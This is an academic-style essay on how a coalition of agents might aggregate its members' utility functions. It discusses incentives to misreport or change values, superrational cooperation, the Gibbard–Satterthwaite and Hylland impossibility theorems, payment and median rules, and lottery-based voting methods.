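Preferences about wildlife are harder to classify as personal or not. People may be willing to pay to preserve whooping cranes they never expect to see. When researchers went back to people who had said they would pay to restore animal populations, about 40% explained that they wanted to do their fair share. Some mentioned the pleasure of knowing that the animals would continue to exist, and others the pleasure of having contributed to a good cause. The person who pays feels these pleasures, so they could count as personal even though they depend on something beyond that person's own life.

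Preferences can also be mixed. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) puts personal preferences that are based on external ones in a separate category. For example, a man may want to live on a quiet street only because he despises the people on the noisy one.

Even a complete record of members' preferences over outcomes would not show whether one member cares about another. If member 1 of the three-project coalition has the utility function x₁ + 0.2x₂, it may care about member 2, or it may just like project 2. The coalition could tell the difference only by finding out what member 1 would want if member 2 came to value project 3 instead of project 2. Member 1 would shift its support from project 2 to project 3 if it cares about member 2, but would keep supporting project 2 if it likes that project for its own sake.

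The same applies to hostility. Member 1 gained earlier by coming to dislike the other two projects. A coalition that counted only personal preferences would have ignored a dislike of the other members, but it would have counted this dislike of their projects. Dworkin's wider definition might exclude that dislike too, as a preference about what other people get. It might also exclude the river foundation's wish to restore a river for the whole town, which is the foundation's only preference.

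## Rules that look past a member's current values

When a coalition averages its members' current utility functions, as Demski proposed, a newcomer loses influence if it comes to care about the coalition before joining and gains influence if it becomes hostile to it. Suppose member 3 of the three-project coalition starts out caring only about project 3. If it joins unchanged, project 3 reaches 0.58. If it first moves halfway to the coalition's objective (the convert), project 3 reaches 0.27, and if it moves the same distance away (the hardliner), project 3 reaches 0.82. Several proposals try to avoid this by basing the weights on something other than what members want now.

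### Does the convert have a complaint?

Demski discussed this problem in 2020 with Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. Demski said he was assuming that an agent existed "before" altruism and chose to add other agents' utility to its own. He wanted the rules to be fair to that agent by not punishing its choice. Hubinger thought an agent that had made this choice should have less weight. He reasoned that someone who cares about a coalition is partly satisfied whenever it helps its other members, and so needs less help with their own projects.

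Hubinger's argument holds if we judge the outcome by current values. The convert's utility function is now ½U₃ + ½M, where M is the average of U₁ and U₂. The coalition advances the three projects by 0.68, 0.68 and 0.27, which the convert values at 0.48. It would value this outcome at 0.27 if it still cared only about project 3. The members' current utilities add up to 1.84, compared with 1.73 if all the projects advanced equally. But the convert would still prefer equal progress, which it values at 0.58 by both its new and old values.

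Demski's argument concerns the earlier decision of whether to convert. An agent that knows the rule and cares only about project 3 will decide not to. Hubinger accepted that the rule could create bad incentives, but he thought decision theory should deal with them, not the utility function. The coalition could define its goal as the sum of its members' current utility functions and still promise converts extra weight, because it foresees that nobody would convert otherwise. If the coalition is still choosing its rule, such a promise would be part of the rule, so this disagreement has little practical effect.

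Hubinger also distinguished between two uses of preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Someone might hold it as a personal moral view, or propose it as a rule that people with different values could agree on. He thought incentives matter for the second use but are a strange thing to consider for the first. A coalition needs a rule its members can agree on, so Demski has the better case whenever members can choose how much to care about each other. Hubinger's argument is stronger when a member has always cared about the others and would do so under any rule.

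Hubinger was willing to reward agents who come to value the coalition as a means to cooperation, but saw no reason to reward those who value it for its own sake. A coalition that followed this advice would reward the first kind of agent and not the second, even if both had the same utility function and behaved the same way. It would also have to find out why each agent had changed.

### Keeping the original functions on record

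A coalition can protect the convert by recording each member's utility function as it was before the member had any reason to change it. It rescales the recorded functions once and adds them with equal weights, whatever the members want now. The convert and the hardliner both have U₃ on record, so project 3 reaches 0.58 in either case.

This removes the penalty for converting but does not make converting worthwhile. Suppose member 3 also has its own supply of effort, as large as the coalition's. The convert puts a third of this effort into the other members' projects, so its own project advances by 0.82 instead of 1. By its original values, it has lost 0.18 and gained nothing in return. The hardliner also loses a little outside the coalition, because it wastes some effort on setting the other projects back. Member 3 therefore does best by keeping its original values.

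The hardliner can still use its current values to decide whether to join. If the coalition badly needs its effort, the hardliner may be able to hold out for more than an equal weight, whatever the record contains.

### What members would want on reflection

Another proposal uses coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more, had thought longer and were more like the people they wished to be. The coalition would need a detailed model of each member and a way to work out what that member would value after reflection. It would then rescale the resulting utility functions and add them up.

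Hubinger thought this would make the order of joining mostly irrelevant, because an agent's extrapolated values should usually be the same whenever it joins. He also thought that changing its current values for strategic reasons would not change an agent's extrapolated values, because these should reflect its general strategy for modifying itself in different situations rather than the version of itself it happens to have become.

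If the convert changed only to get along with the coalition, reflection should lead it back to U₃, and its project would reach 0.58. If it changed because it became convinced that the other projects mattered, reflection might confirm the change, in which case its project would reach only 0.27. The hardliner would likewise lose its advantage if its hostility was only a strategy, but might keep it if the hostility survived reflection. Unlike a record, this rule can allow for a sincere change of mind. It could also help agents who are unsure of their values, since they could join before settling them.

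However, nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation, and members would have a reason to argue for whichever method favoured them. A hardliner could also give itself a strong aversion to changing its values again, and an extrapolation from its current values might then leave its hostility in place. The coalition could start from the hardliner's earlier values instead, but it would need a record of them.

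### Returning a little more concern than one receives

Demski often thinks about cooperation using a generalised version of NicerBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes NicerBot as cooperating with a slightly higher probability than its opponent does, which requires a reliable prediction of the opponent's behaviour. If the margin is 5 percentage points, it cooperates 5% of the time with a program that always defects. Two NicerBots cannot each be more likely to cooperate than the other, so the only consistent prediction is that both always cooperate. If each only matched the other's probability, a prediction that neither would ever cooperate would be just as consistent.

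In Demski's version, an agent cares about each of the others slightly more than that agent cares about it. He considers this a fairly good strategy for any game, though he does not claim it is the best.

In the three-project coalition, we can measure a newcomer's concern by the weight it gives to each existing member's original function when its own has a weight of 1. The convert's concern is 0.5, an unchanged newcomer's is 0 and the hardliner's is about −0.17. Suppose members 1 and 2 each have a weight of 1, and the coalition gives the newcomer's original function a weight equal to its concern plus 0.1, up to a maximum of 1. The last column shows the result.

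| Member 3 before joining | Project 3 if the coalition averages current functions | Project 3 if it averages recorded functions | Project 3 under reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Unchanged | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Hardliner | 0.82 | 0.58 | −0.05 |

Reciprocity makes conversion worthwhile by member 3's original values, because converting gains it 0.32 inside the coalition and loses it only 0.18 from its own effort. But the rule is harsh on a newcomer that hasn't changed its values and merely has a different project. It also gives the hardliner's utility function a slightly negative weight, which violates Strong Pareto. The coalition could prevent this by never letting a weight fall below zero.

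The weights depend on current concern, so a hardliner who could convincingly fake the convert's concern would get the convert's weight. The coalition also has to know the existing members' original utility functions to tell whether a newcomer cares about them.

Demski concedes that the strategy mixes decision theory with the utility function, because how much an agent cares depends partly on how others will respond. He suggests that human values may have a similarly mixed origin. Evolution modified people's values, and he thinks the result is partly like a bargain that accounted for the risk of being exploited.

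### Cooperating without any contact

Agents might also choose weights as if they did not yet know their own values or circumstances. Much of the work on this idea concerns agents who cannot communicate. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) considers civilisations too far apart to affect one another, so none of them can offer a deal or punish anyone for breaking one. They may still care about what happens in one another's regions, so each could benefit if the others took its values into account.

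The argument that they can cooperate anyway relies on superrationality, which Douglas Hofstadter named in 1983. In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game, 20 people each send a C or a D without communicating. Sending a C gives each of the other 19 people $2, and sending a D gives the sender $5. Whatever the others do, each person earns $5 more by sending a D. But each person gets $38 if everyone sends a C and only $5 if everyone sends a D.

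If the players were exact copies of one another in identical circumstances, they would all send the same letter, so each would in effect be choosing between $38 and $5. Players who merely think alike can't be sure of sending the same letter, but one who decides on C has some reason to expect more Cs from the others. C has the higher expected payoff if choosing it makes each of the others at least 14 percentage points more likely to have chosen it too.

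Under causal decision theory, this reasoning fails because only an action's effects count, and one player's letter has no effect on anybody else's. Under other theories, what the action reveals about the other players also counts. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, a standard test case, and about 20% gave the other answer. Oesterheld thinks the conditions for superrationality are rarely met on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices.

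Suppose the members of the three-project coalition live in three distant regions, each with one unit of effort. Each member cares about the total progress on its own project across all regions.

| How every member divides its effort | Total progress on each project |
|---|---|
| Cares only about its own project | 1.00 |
| Gives its own project twice the weight of each other project | 1.63 |
| Gives all the projects equal weight | 1.73 |

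Spreading the effort helps because each project has diminishing returns in every region. Oesterheld argues that agents who still favour their own values even slightly are likely to miss some gains, so they should all maximise the same impartially weighted sum. He did not have a formal proof, but Treutlein (2023) shows in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that all the cooperators must maximise the same weighted sum to reach a Pareto optimal outcome.

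A member could do even better by working only on its own project while the other two spread their effort, since its project would then reach 2.15. Cooperating is worthwhile only if its decision to do so makes each of the others about 37 percentage points more likely to cooperate. The correlation has to be stronger than in Hofstadter's game because only two others can cooperate in return.

The same reasoning applies to changes of values. Oesterheld says that agents cannot cheat at superrational cooperation, because an agent that looks for ways to cheat should expect similar agents to do the same. If all three members became hardliners, each project would advance by only 0.65. If all three became converts, each giving the other two projects half the weight of its own, each project would advance by 1.63. A member that expects the others to make the same choice therefore has a good reason to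 convert and no reason to become a hardliner. This does not deter an agent from becoming a hardliner if its choice gives it little evidence about what the others will do.

### Finding weights that everyone would accept

Oesterheld would prefer to weight the members' utility functions so that everyone gains the same amount from cooperating. He does not think the members should simply normalise the functions, because if a millionaire and a beggar had equal weights, the millionaire might spend half of her resources on the beggar's goals and get little in return. He leaves open how to measure the gains and whether members with more resources should gain more.

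Treutlein also objects that normalisation, including variance normalisation, can leave an agent worse off than it would be without cooperation. He suggests Nash's bargaining rule, because agents who can't communicate need a solution each is likely to think of independently, and the axioms behind Nash's rule make it stand out. But it is unclear what the disagreement point should be, since nobody bargains.

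In Treutlein's model, each agent has a type, which consists of its values and circumstances. All agents start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is, then update them after learning their own type. A deal specifies what every type will do, so agents can work out the deal before they know their own types.

Suppose there are two types of agent, progress again equals the square root of effort, and there are so many agents that each can ignore its own contribution. If both types think that half of the other agents share their values, cooperation raises each type's expected utility by 41%. If both think that three quarters do, the gain is only 5%, because each type expects fewer agents of the other type to help it and more agents of its own type to spend effort helping the other.

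A subgroup may still prefer to cooperate only among themselves. Treutlein shows that if each agent's utility is the sum of what every agent contributes to it, there is always an outcome that no subgroup has a reason to leave. This assumes that a subgroup expects those left behind to choose, from the responses that are Pareto optimal for them, the one that is worst for the subgroup. If those left behind would instead go back to pursuing their own goals, there may be no such outcome.

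### Weights from before the facts were known

The best weights can depend on when the agents choose them. Oesterheld gives an example in which two agents, here called Alice and Bob, will each control a distant cake machine. Alice likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and Bob has the opposite preference. On the first day, they do not know which flavour the machine will make. On the second day, they find out, and each presses one of two buttons. One button sends some cake to the person who presses it, and the other sends 20% more cake to the other person.

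Suppose the two flavours are equally likely, the first button sends one cake, and a cake is worth 2 to whoever prefers its flavour and 1 to the other.

| When they set the weights | Whoever prefers the flavour gets | The other gets | Each expects on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never: each keeps their own cake | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| After learning the flavour | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Before learning the flavour | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

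With equal weights chosen on the first day, all the cake goes to whoever prefers its flavour. If the cake is vanilla, Alice gets nothing and would do better by abandoning the agreement. But on the first day, both agents expect more if they will keep the original weights, so Oesterheld recommends that they do. He calls these weights updateless because the agents do not revise them after learning who will benefit.

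In *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Lukas Gloor applies the idea to two brothers sharing a pizza, one of whom is hungrier and likes pizza more. They might normally take half each. But before they knew who would be hungrier, both might have agreed to give the hungrier one more. An updateless compromise would follow that agreement even though they never made it.

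The pizza example also applies to the hardliner. If one brother skips lunch to get a larger share, his hunger is no longer a matter of luck. Brothers who planned ahead would not agree to reward this, because both would then skip lunch. Likewise, agents who chose weights before anyone had changed would have no reason to reward hardening or punish conversion. If the convert and the hardliner were in otherwise identical situations, the agents would give them equal weights, and project 3 would reach 0.58 in both cases. They might still give more weight to someone born with stronger preferences.

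To do that, they would need a way to compare the strength of different agents' preferences. Treutlein points out in an online comment that not knowing which person you will be does not by itself justify equal weights, because each person's utility function can have any scale. The brothers can compare their hunger fairly easily, but a river foundation and a library foundation have no common measure.

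Gloor is sceptical about using updateless compromise for cooperation between distant agents. People may not keep to it once they learn they are on the losing side. Most people also have some idea from the start whether their values would benefit. If someone commits because they expect to win, they cannot assume that an agent who expects to lose will commit too. Gloor does think it may be reasonable for people to honour a commitment they never made if they later conclude that making it would have been rational.

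### Deciding which values are original

All of these rules may depend on what an agent wanted at some earlier time, and it isn't obvious which time to choose. Gloor considers the moment when someone first understood decision theory well enough to see the benefits of such a commitment. He also mentions ignoring even what one knows about which value systems are easier to benefit, but says he does not understand how that would work.

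For the town's river foundation, the coalition might use the trustees' views when they joined, their views before they heard of the coalition, or the foundation's charter. The charter is the hardest of these to manipulate, but it could give weight to a goal that no living trustee has. This would happen if the founders wanted to straighten the river for barges and their successors gradually came to prefer restoring it. Some members may also have no earlier self of the kind Demski has in mind, such as a brother who has loved his siblings for as long as he can remember and so never chose to become less selfish.

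Even if the members agree on a date, someone has to find out what each of them wanted then. Ngo's doubts about uncovering a capable AI's original values apply here too. The coalition could instead ask members to register their values before it chooses any projects, but they could lie. If member 3 knew what the other two would register, it could use the same lie that worked under normalisation and raise its project from 0.58 to 0.71. The lie could not be corrected later, because the coalition would be bound to the registered values.

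An agent that expects a record date can also change its values before that date. An earlier date increases the agent's loss from doing this, because it has to act on its new values for longer. Under normalisation, one small change of values gave member 3 a gain of 0.064 inside the coalition and a loss of 0.034 outside it. If an earlier date doubled the loss to 0.068, that change would no longer be worthwhile, but an even smaller one would be. The coalition could choose a past date without warning, but agents who expected this might distort their values early in case they ever joined a coalition.

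Sincere changes of mind cause the opposite problem. Suppose member 3 thinks carefully about the other projects and comes to share the coalition's objective completely. All three members now want only M, but under the recorded functions the coalition still spends a third of its effort on project 3. M is then 0.58, while spending everything on the first two projects would raise it to 0.71. Every member would prefer the second allocation, so following the recorded functions violates the Pareto condition as judged by the members' current values.

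The coalition could let members amend their recorded utility functions, but only if the amendment made them worse off according to the function already on record. Member 3 could then give up its claim to project 3, while the hardliner could not gain influence. But this rule would also reject honest changes that happened to increase a member's influence. Even if the river foundation's zealots had studied half-restored rivers for years before deciding that such rivers were worthless, the manager would still have to give the mixed plan a 7 on their behalf.

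## How far any rule can remove the incentive to distort

Every rule discussed so far either rewards some false report or requires knowing what the coalition's members used to want. Theorems published or circulated between 1973 and 1980 leave little room for a better rule.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the best-known theorem on this question, in 1973 and 1975. It covers rules that let members submit any ranking of the options and use those rankings, without chance, to choose a single winner. According to the encyclopedia entry *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, any such rule makes one member a dictator, limits the possible winners to two, or sometimes rewards a member for voting insincerely.

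A majority vote between two options is strategy-proof, but with three options a member can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences. Suppose a rule always chooses the option that beats each of the others in a majority vote, if there is one. Member 1 ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, member 2 ranks them B, C, A, and member 3 ranks them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no option beats both of the others, and the rule has to choose in some other way. If it picks C, member 1 gets its last choice. Member 1 can report B as its favourite instead, which makes B beat both of the others, and it prefers B to C. If the rule picks A or B, member 2 or member 3 respectively can gain in the same way. Member 1 could also get B chosen by changing its values so that it actually likes B best, and it would be better off by its original ranking.

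If a rule doesn't use chance, asking members for utility functions instead of rankings doesn't remove the incentive to distort, because Gibbard's 1973 version of the theorem also covers rules in which members grade the options.

### Rules that use lotteries

In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied rules that choose a lottery over the options. He proved that such a rule is strategy-proof only if it is a random mixture of rules that each either let only one member affect the result or allow only two fixed options to win. For example, the coalition could draw two of three plans at random and hold a majority vote between them. Nobody would gain by lying, but a plan that every member liked best would still lose a third of the time, because it would not be drawn.

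If the rule must never choose an option when everyone prefers another one, only random dictatorships remain. In a random dictatorship, each member has a fixed chance of being the dictator, and the dictator's favourite wins.

Gibbard's rules use only rankings, whereas a coalition that adds up utility functions also uses how strongly its members prefer one option to another. Aanund Hylland extended the result to such rules in 1980, in a paper he never published. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, state the premises:

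- There is a finite list of at least three options.
- A member may have any utility function with a single favourite. The favourite scores 1 and the worst option 0.
- The rule turns the members' utility functions into a probability for each option.
- Members compare lotteries by expected utility, and no member ever gains by misreporting.
- If all the members have the same favourite, it wins for certain. This condition is called Unanimity.

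Only random dictatorships satisfy all of these conditions. Such a rule can use only each member's favorite option, even though it receives all the numbers the members report.

Two members and three options are enough to show the main idea of the proof. Suppose member 1's favourite is A and member 2's is B, but member 2 values A at 0.999 and C at much less. Member 2 could claim that A was its favourite, and A would then win for certain by Unanimity. An honest report must therefore be worth at least 0.999 to member 2, which leaves almost no probability for C. The rest of member 1's utility function cannot affect how the probability is divided between A and B, because member 1 would otherwise report whichever function gave A the larger share. Call A's share λ and B's 1 − λ. Further comparisons of this kind show that λ is the same whichever two options are the favourites.

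Now suppose that both members like C almost as much as their own favourites, and that the rule gives C some chance of winning. Consider a different member 1, one that likes C best, likes A almost as much and values B at 0. If it is honest, C wins with probability λ and B wins otherwise. If it pretends that A is its favourite and C a close second, it avoids B whenever A or C wins. Since lying must not pay, the combined chance of A and C can't be more than λ. By the same argument for member 2, the combined chance of B and C can't be more than 1 − λ. Adding the two limits gives

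P(A) + P(B) + 2P(C) ≤ 1

The three probabilities add up to 1, so P(C) must be 0. For larger groups, the proof treats two members as one and repeats the argument.

In an erratum to the published version, Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) acknowledged a gap that John Hegeman of Stanford had found. The two limits add up to 1 only if A's share is λ whichever of the two members is nearly indifferent. They could prove this only with an extra assumption, for example that an option everyone likes least never wins. Hylland's own proof and a later one by Nandeibam also support the theorem.

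Strategy-proofness may be too strong a requirement, because honesty must be best whatever the others report. McLennan (2007) studied rules based on rankings and required honesty to be best only for voters who believe the others' preferences are drawn independently from some distribution, as one might in a large election. With three or more options, the rule still has to be a random dictatorship. Variance normalisation rewarded honesty only for members with one particular belief about which options were in contention, whereas McLennan's condition covers every distribution the voters might have in mind.

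### What honesty costs

Suppose one member values A at 1 and B at 0, the other values B at 1 and A at 0, and both value C at 0.9. Under a random dictatorship with equal chances, each has an expected utility of 0.5. Choosing C would give them 0.9 each, but a random dictatorship never chooses it because it is neither member's favourite.

The loss can be much larger in a bigger group. Dutta and colleagues describe 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but share the same second choice, and that second choice never wins. If each voter values the second choice at 0.9 and the other voters' favourites at almost nothing, each voter's expected utility is about 0.001.

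Gibbard also proved that if a strategy-proof rule based on rankings must always choose a lottery that is Pareto optimal before the draw, the same member has to be the dictator every time. A coalition that uses rankings and shares power must therefore accept either that members can sometimes gain by misreporting or that some of its lotteries won't be Pareto optimal.

Hylland's theorem does not apply directly to the three-project coalition, because the coalition has infinitely many possible outcomes and its members' utility functions all have the same simple form. A similar conflict still arises. Suppose each member names its favourite outcome, and the coalition carries out the average of the three. Honest members name (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so each project advances by 0.333. If member 3 instead names (−0.5, −0.5, 0.707), the lie that worked under normalisation, its own project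 advances by only 0.236. Each member controls a third of the average, and its best choice doesn't depend on what the others name.

However, this rule leaves two thirds of the effort unused. The coalition could scale the average up until it used all the effort, and every project would reach 0.577. But that would turn the rule back into the normalised sum and make lying worthwhile, since the same lie raised member 3 to 0.707 under that rule.

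Dutta and colleagues found an exception to Hylland's theorem for members who cannot have very slight preferences. If all utilities are multiples of 0.1, a strategy-proof rule in the example with A, B and C can give C a chance of up to 1/11, which raises each member's expected utility from 0.5 to about 0.54. As the steps between utilities shrink, the chance of a compromise falls towards zero.

### Payments, medians and inspections

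A coalition can avoid these theorems by changing their conditions, for example by charging members for their influence. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, each member reports what every option is worth to it in money. The option with the highest total wins, and each member pays the amount by which its report lowers the total value that the others receive.

Suppose every point in the town's table is worth $1,000 to the foundation that gave it. If everyone is honest, the mixed plan wins and nobody pays. If the river foundation gives the mixed plan a 0, the river plan wins, and the combined value to the other two foundations falls from $16,000 to $7,000. The river foundation must then pay the $9,000 difference for a change worth only $3,000 to it. Zealots who sincerely hated the mixed plan would pay the same amount, so the old trustees would have no reason to appoint them.

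This works only if the members have money, or something like it, that each values at a steady rate. The payments may also have to leave the coalition. Suppose only two foundations remain, and one values its plan at $10,000 while the other values a rival plan at $8,000. The first foundation gets its plan and pays $8,000. If that money went to the second, the second would have claimed its plan was worth $9,900 to raise the payment. Members can also cheat together. If two members both claim that the river plan is worth a million dollars, neither changes the result alone, so neither pays. One member who joins under two names can do the same.

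Another way is to restrict the preferences that members may have. Suppose three members are choosing a thermostat setting between 0 and 10. Each has an ideal setting and likes other settings less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If the ideals are 6, 7 and 9 and the coalition uses the mean of the reports, honest reports give 7.33. The first member finds this too warm and reports a lower number, and the others respond by reporting higher ones. The reports settle at 0, 10 and 10, which give 6.67. The second and third members would both like a higher setting but are already reporting the maximum.

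If the coalition uses the median instead, honest reports give 7. The first member would prefer a lower setting, but any report below 7 leaves the median where it is, and a report above 7 can only raise it. Likewise, the third member would prefer a higher setting but can only lower the median. The second already has its ideal. None of them can gain by changing its ideal, either. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that rules are strategy-proof if they take the median of the members' ideals and some fixed numbers that the coalition chooses in advance.

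The median does not reflect how much anyone cares. If 7 were barely noticeable to the first two members and miserable for the third, the result would be the same. The median rule also depends on the options lying along a single line. Dutta and colleagues report that the random dictatorship result applies again when the options vary in more than one dimension, even if every member still has one ideal point. Experiments are needed to find out whether people really exaggerate under the mean and tell the truth under the median.

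A third possibility is to check the reports. Member 3's best lie in the three-project coalition points 45 degrees away from its true utility function. If inspectors could catch any report more than 10 degrees from the truth, the best remaining lie would raise member 3's project from 0.577 to 0.622, instead of to 0.707. Better inspections would reduce the gain further, but no inspection of current values would stop member 3 from actually changing them.

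### Bargaining over procedures

Ngo argued in 2025 that a group usually cannot build an agent that maximises a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, because the only general way to learn those functions is to ask the members. He concluded that agents that cannot guarantee one another's honesty should adopt an incentive-compatible procedure, one that each member does best by following. They could give each member sole control of one type of decision, pick a member at random to make each decision, or vote between two options.

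He also suggested the members should bargain over procedures rather than outcomes. To bargain over outcomes, they would have to agree in advance on what to do in every situation that might arise, while a procedure also works in situations nobody has thought of. They could still use something like Nash's rule to choose between procedures.

His best-known example is cut-and-choose, in which Alice cuts a cake and Bob takes the piece he prefers. Suppose half of the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla. Alice likes both equally, and Bob likes only chocolate. If Alice knows this, she can put slightly more than half of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece, and Alice gets about 74% of the cake. So cut-and-choose isn't strategy-proof in the strict sense, although it guarantees each of them at least half of the cake by their own standards.

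For disagreements about values, Ngo favours a method from Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). A person who is unsure which moral theory is right gives each theory delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely the theory is to be true. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

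In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She is 40% confident that only human welfare matters, in which case she should have the pie, which she would enjoy most. She puts 30% on a theory that also counts the welfare of pigs but not clams, 10% on one that counts all animals, and 20% on one that forbids pork. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to agree on the curry. Few would choose it first, but none strongly objects to it, and every delegate has a reason to bargain to remove the chance of a result it would hate.

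This differs from a random dictatorship because the delegates bargain, but bargaining requires deals that they cannot break. In the earlier example, two members both value C at 0.9. The table shows their expected utilities if each has one vote, with member 1's first.

| | Member 2 votes for B | Member 2 votes for C |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 votes for A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.95 and 0.45 |
| Member 1 votes for C | 0.45 and 0.95 | 0.9 and 0.9 |

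Each member gains 0.05 by voting for its own favourite, whatever the other does. They are in a prisoner's dilemma because the vote is strategy-proof, which means a member always does best by voting for its favourite, even when everyone would gain if nobody did.

If the members can make binding deals, they can again gain by changing their values. Suppose there is another compromise, D, worth 0.7 to member 1 and 0.97 to member 2. If member 2 comes to value C at only 0.4, it will prefer its even chance of B to a deal on C, and member 1 will have to offer D. By its original values, member 2 gains 0.07, while member 1 loses 0.2. Ngo acknowledges that bargaining gives agents an incentive to start from extreme positions.

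Newberry and Ord can avoid some of these problems because their delegates are imaginary. They suggest that the delegates should believe a lottery will decide, while the option with the most votes actually wins. They also note that one could stipulate that the delegates have no incentive to misrepresent their preferences. A coalition can't stipulate what real agents believe or what incentives they have.

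Choosing procedures instead of outcomes also moves some of the lying to an earlier stage. Suppose Alice and Bob face two decisions. Getting her way is worth 10 to Alice in the first and 1 in the second, and the reverse is true for Bob. If they toss a coin for each decision, each expects 5.5. If each controls the decision they care about more, each gets 10. But they can divide the decisions this way only if they know who cares more about which, and under Nash's rule they can gain by lying about that too. Ngo's approach probably still helps, since people who don't yet know which decisions they will face have less idea which lies would benefit them.

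### Does incentive compatibility rule anything out?

One commenter objected that Ngo's requirement is almost empty because of the revelation principle. Any procedure in which members behave strategically can be modified by adding a manager who asks for their true values and then carries out their best strategies for them. Under the new procedure, members do best by reporting their values honestly.

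In the thermostat example, the manager asks for the members' ideals, hears 6, 7 and 9, and submits 0, 10 and 10 to the mean rule on their behalf, which gives a setting of 6.67. This manager always chooses the median of the three members' ideals and the fixed numbers 3.33 and 6.67, so the new procedure is one of Moulin's strategy-proof rules. Nobody gains by lying to the manager, but the members are no better off than when they exaggerated for themselves.

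The commenter is right that incentive compatibility does little to narrow the kinds of procedure a coalition might use, but it does limit the results. No manager can always deliver the mean of members' true ideals (7.33 here) if members can lie about them. The revelation principle also strengthens Hylland's theorem. If a procedure of any kind gives each member a strategy that is best whatever the others do, some strategy-proof rule produces the same results, and under Hylland's premises that rule must be a random dictatorship.

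The same commenter thought Ngo had confused outcomes with the mechanisms that produce them. A market can reach a Pareto optimal outcome without anybody stating a utility function if trading costs nothing, everyone has the same information and competition is perfect. An outsider could then describe the group as maximising a weighted sum, even though nobody calculated one.

With few traders, however, people can distort a market by acting as if they had other tastes. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same tastes as in the earlier bargaining example, where she cared more about wine and he cared more about cheese. This time, she owns the kilo of cheese and he owns the litre of wine. If both trade honestly, she again ends up with three quarters of the wine and a quarter of the cheese. If she trades as if she cared equally about both, the price of wine falls by a third, and she gets the same amount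 of wine but keeps half of the cheese instead of a quarter. In a market with thousands of buyers, she would hardly affect the price, but a coalition of three is closer to the two-person market. An ordinary market also works badly for something everyone shares, such as the town's river.

Another commenter defended weighted sums more directly, arguing that if two AIs merge in a way that falls short of the Pareto frontier, both could do better with a different merger, so they should choose one that reaches it. Ngo replied that reaching the frontier often means concentrating power in one agent, which the others would have no reason to trust. He compared the other agents to countries that accept the inefficiency of democratic competition because they don't want a dictator.

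Gibbard's theorem suggests that agents that can only ask one another about their values have to accept some waste, some lying or a dictator. Agents can reach the Pareto frontier if they can verify one another's values and jointly build a successor that none of them controls.

### Voting methods that make compromise safe

A coalition can give up strategy-proofness and look for a rule that finds good compromises even when its members vote strategically. *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2021) proposes two such rules. Both are meant to let every group of voters secure a share of the winning probability equal to its share of the votes, so that a majority can't shut out a minority. Random ballots also achieve this, but they give nobody a reason to support a compromise, as the table of votes showed.

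Their first method, the Nash Lottery, asks voters to rate every option from 0 to 100 and chooses the winning probabilities that maximise the product of the voters' expected ratings. If our two members honestly rate C at 90, C wins for certain. But if member 1 rates it at 11, the lottery gives A a 44% chance and C a 56% chance. Member 1's true expected utility rises to 0.94, and member 2's falls to 0.51. If both rate C at 11, C has no chance of winning and each member's expected utility falls back to 0.5.

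Member 2 can protect itself by rating C at 50. If member 1 then rates C below 50, C drops out of the lottery. If both rate C at 50, C ties with an even lottery between A and B. As long as the coalition breaks that tie in favour of C, C wins for certain and neither member can gain by changing its report. Heitzig and Simmons prove more generally that the compromise wins in situations like this one, both when voters are sincere and in one kind of strategic equilibrium. Reports in that kind of equilibrium need not be honest, but they produce the same result as honest reports.

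Their second method, Maximal Partial Consensus (MaxParC), treats each rating as a conditional promise to approve. A rating of 30 means "I approve of this option if fewer than 30% of voters do not." After determining which options each voter approves of, the method draws one ballot at random. The winner is the option with the most approvals among those that this voter approves of.

This removes the dilemma over C. If both members rate it at 50, each promises to approve of C only if the other does, so C is certain to win. If member 2 withdraws its support, member 1 also stops supporting C, and both fall from 0.9 to 0.5. Neither can get the 0.95 that a member could get by breaking the deal under random ballots.

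The method can also handle a compromise that only some voters like. Suppose three factions have 40%, 35% and 25% of the votes, and the first two like a compromise that the third dislikes. If everyone in the first two factions rates it at 26, they all approve of it, and it gets a 75% chance of winning, while the smallest faction's favourite gets 25%. If a single percentage point of voters withdrew, the condition for approval would fail and everyone's vote would return to their own favourite. Heitzig and Simmons point out that if a method without chance let the two larger factions secure their compromise, it would also let them shut out the smallest.

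The study tested ten voting methods on more than 2.5 million simulated decisions and measured each voter's satisfaction on a scale from 0% for their least preferred option to 100% for their favourite.

| Method | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Plurality, approval, range and instant-runoff voting | About 67% |
| Nash Lottery and MaxParC | 61% |
| Random ballot | 57% |

MaxParC used only about 60% as much randomness as random ballots, by a standard measure. Simulated voters who voted strategically gained no clear advantage over those who followed a simple rule of thumb. This is encouraging, but the result depends on how the simulated voters chose their strategies. Heitzig and Simmons have not tested the methods on people, and they recommend the methods mainly for everyday decisions, where luck evens out over time. A town that votes once on a twenty-year budget would have less reason to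 accept a 25% chance of a plan that most people hate.

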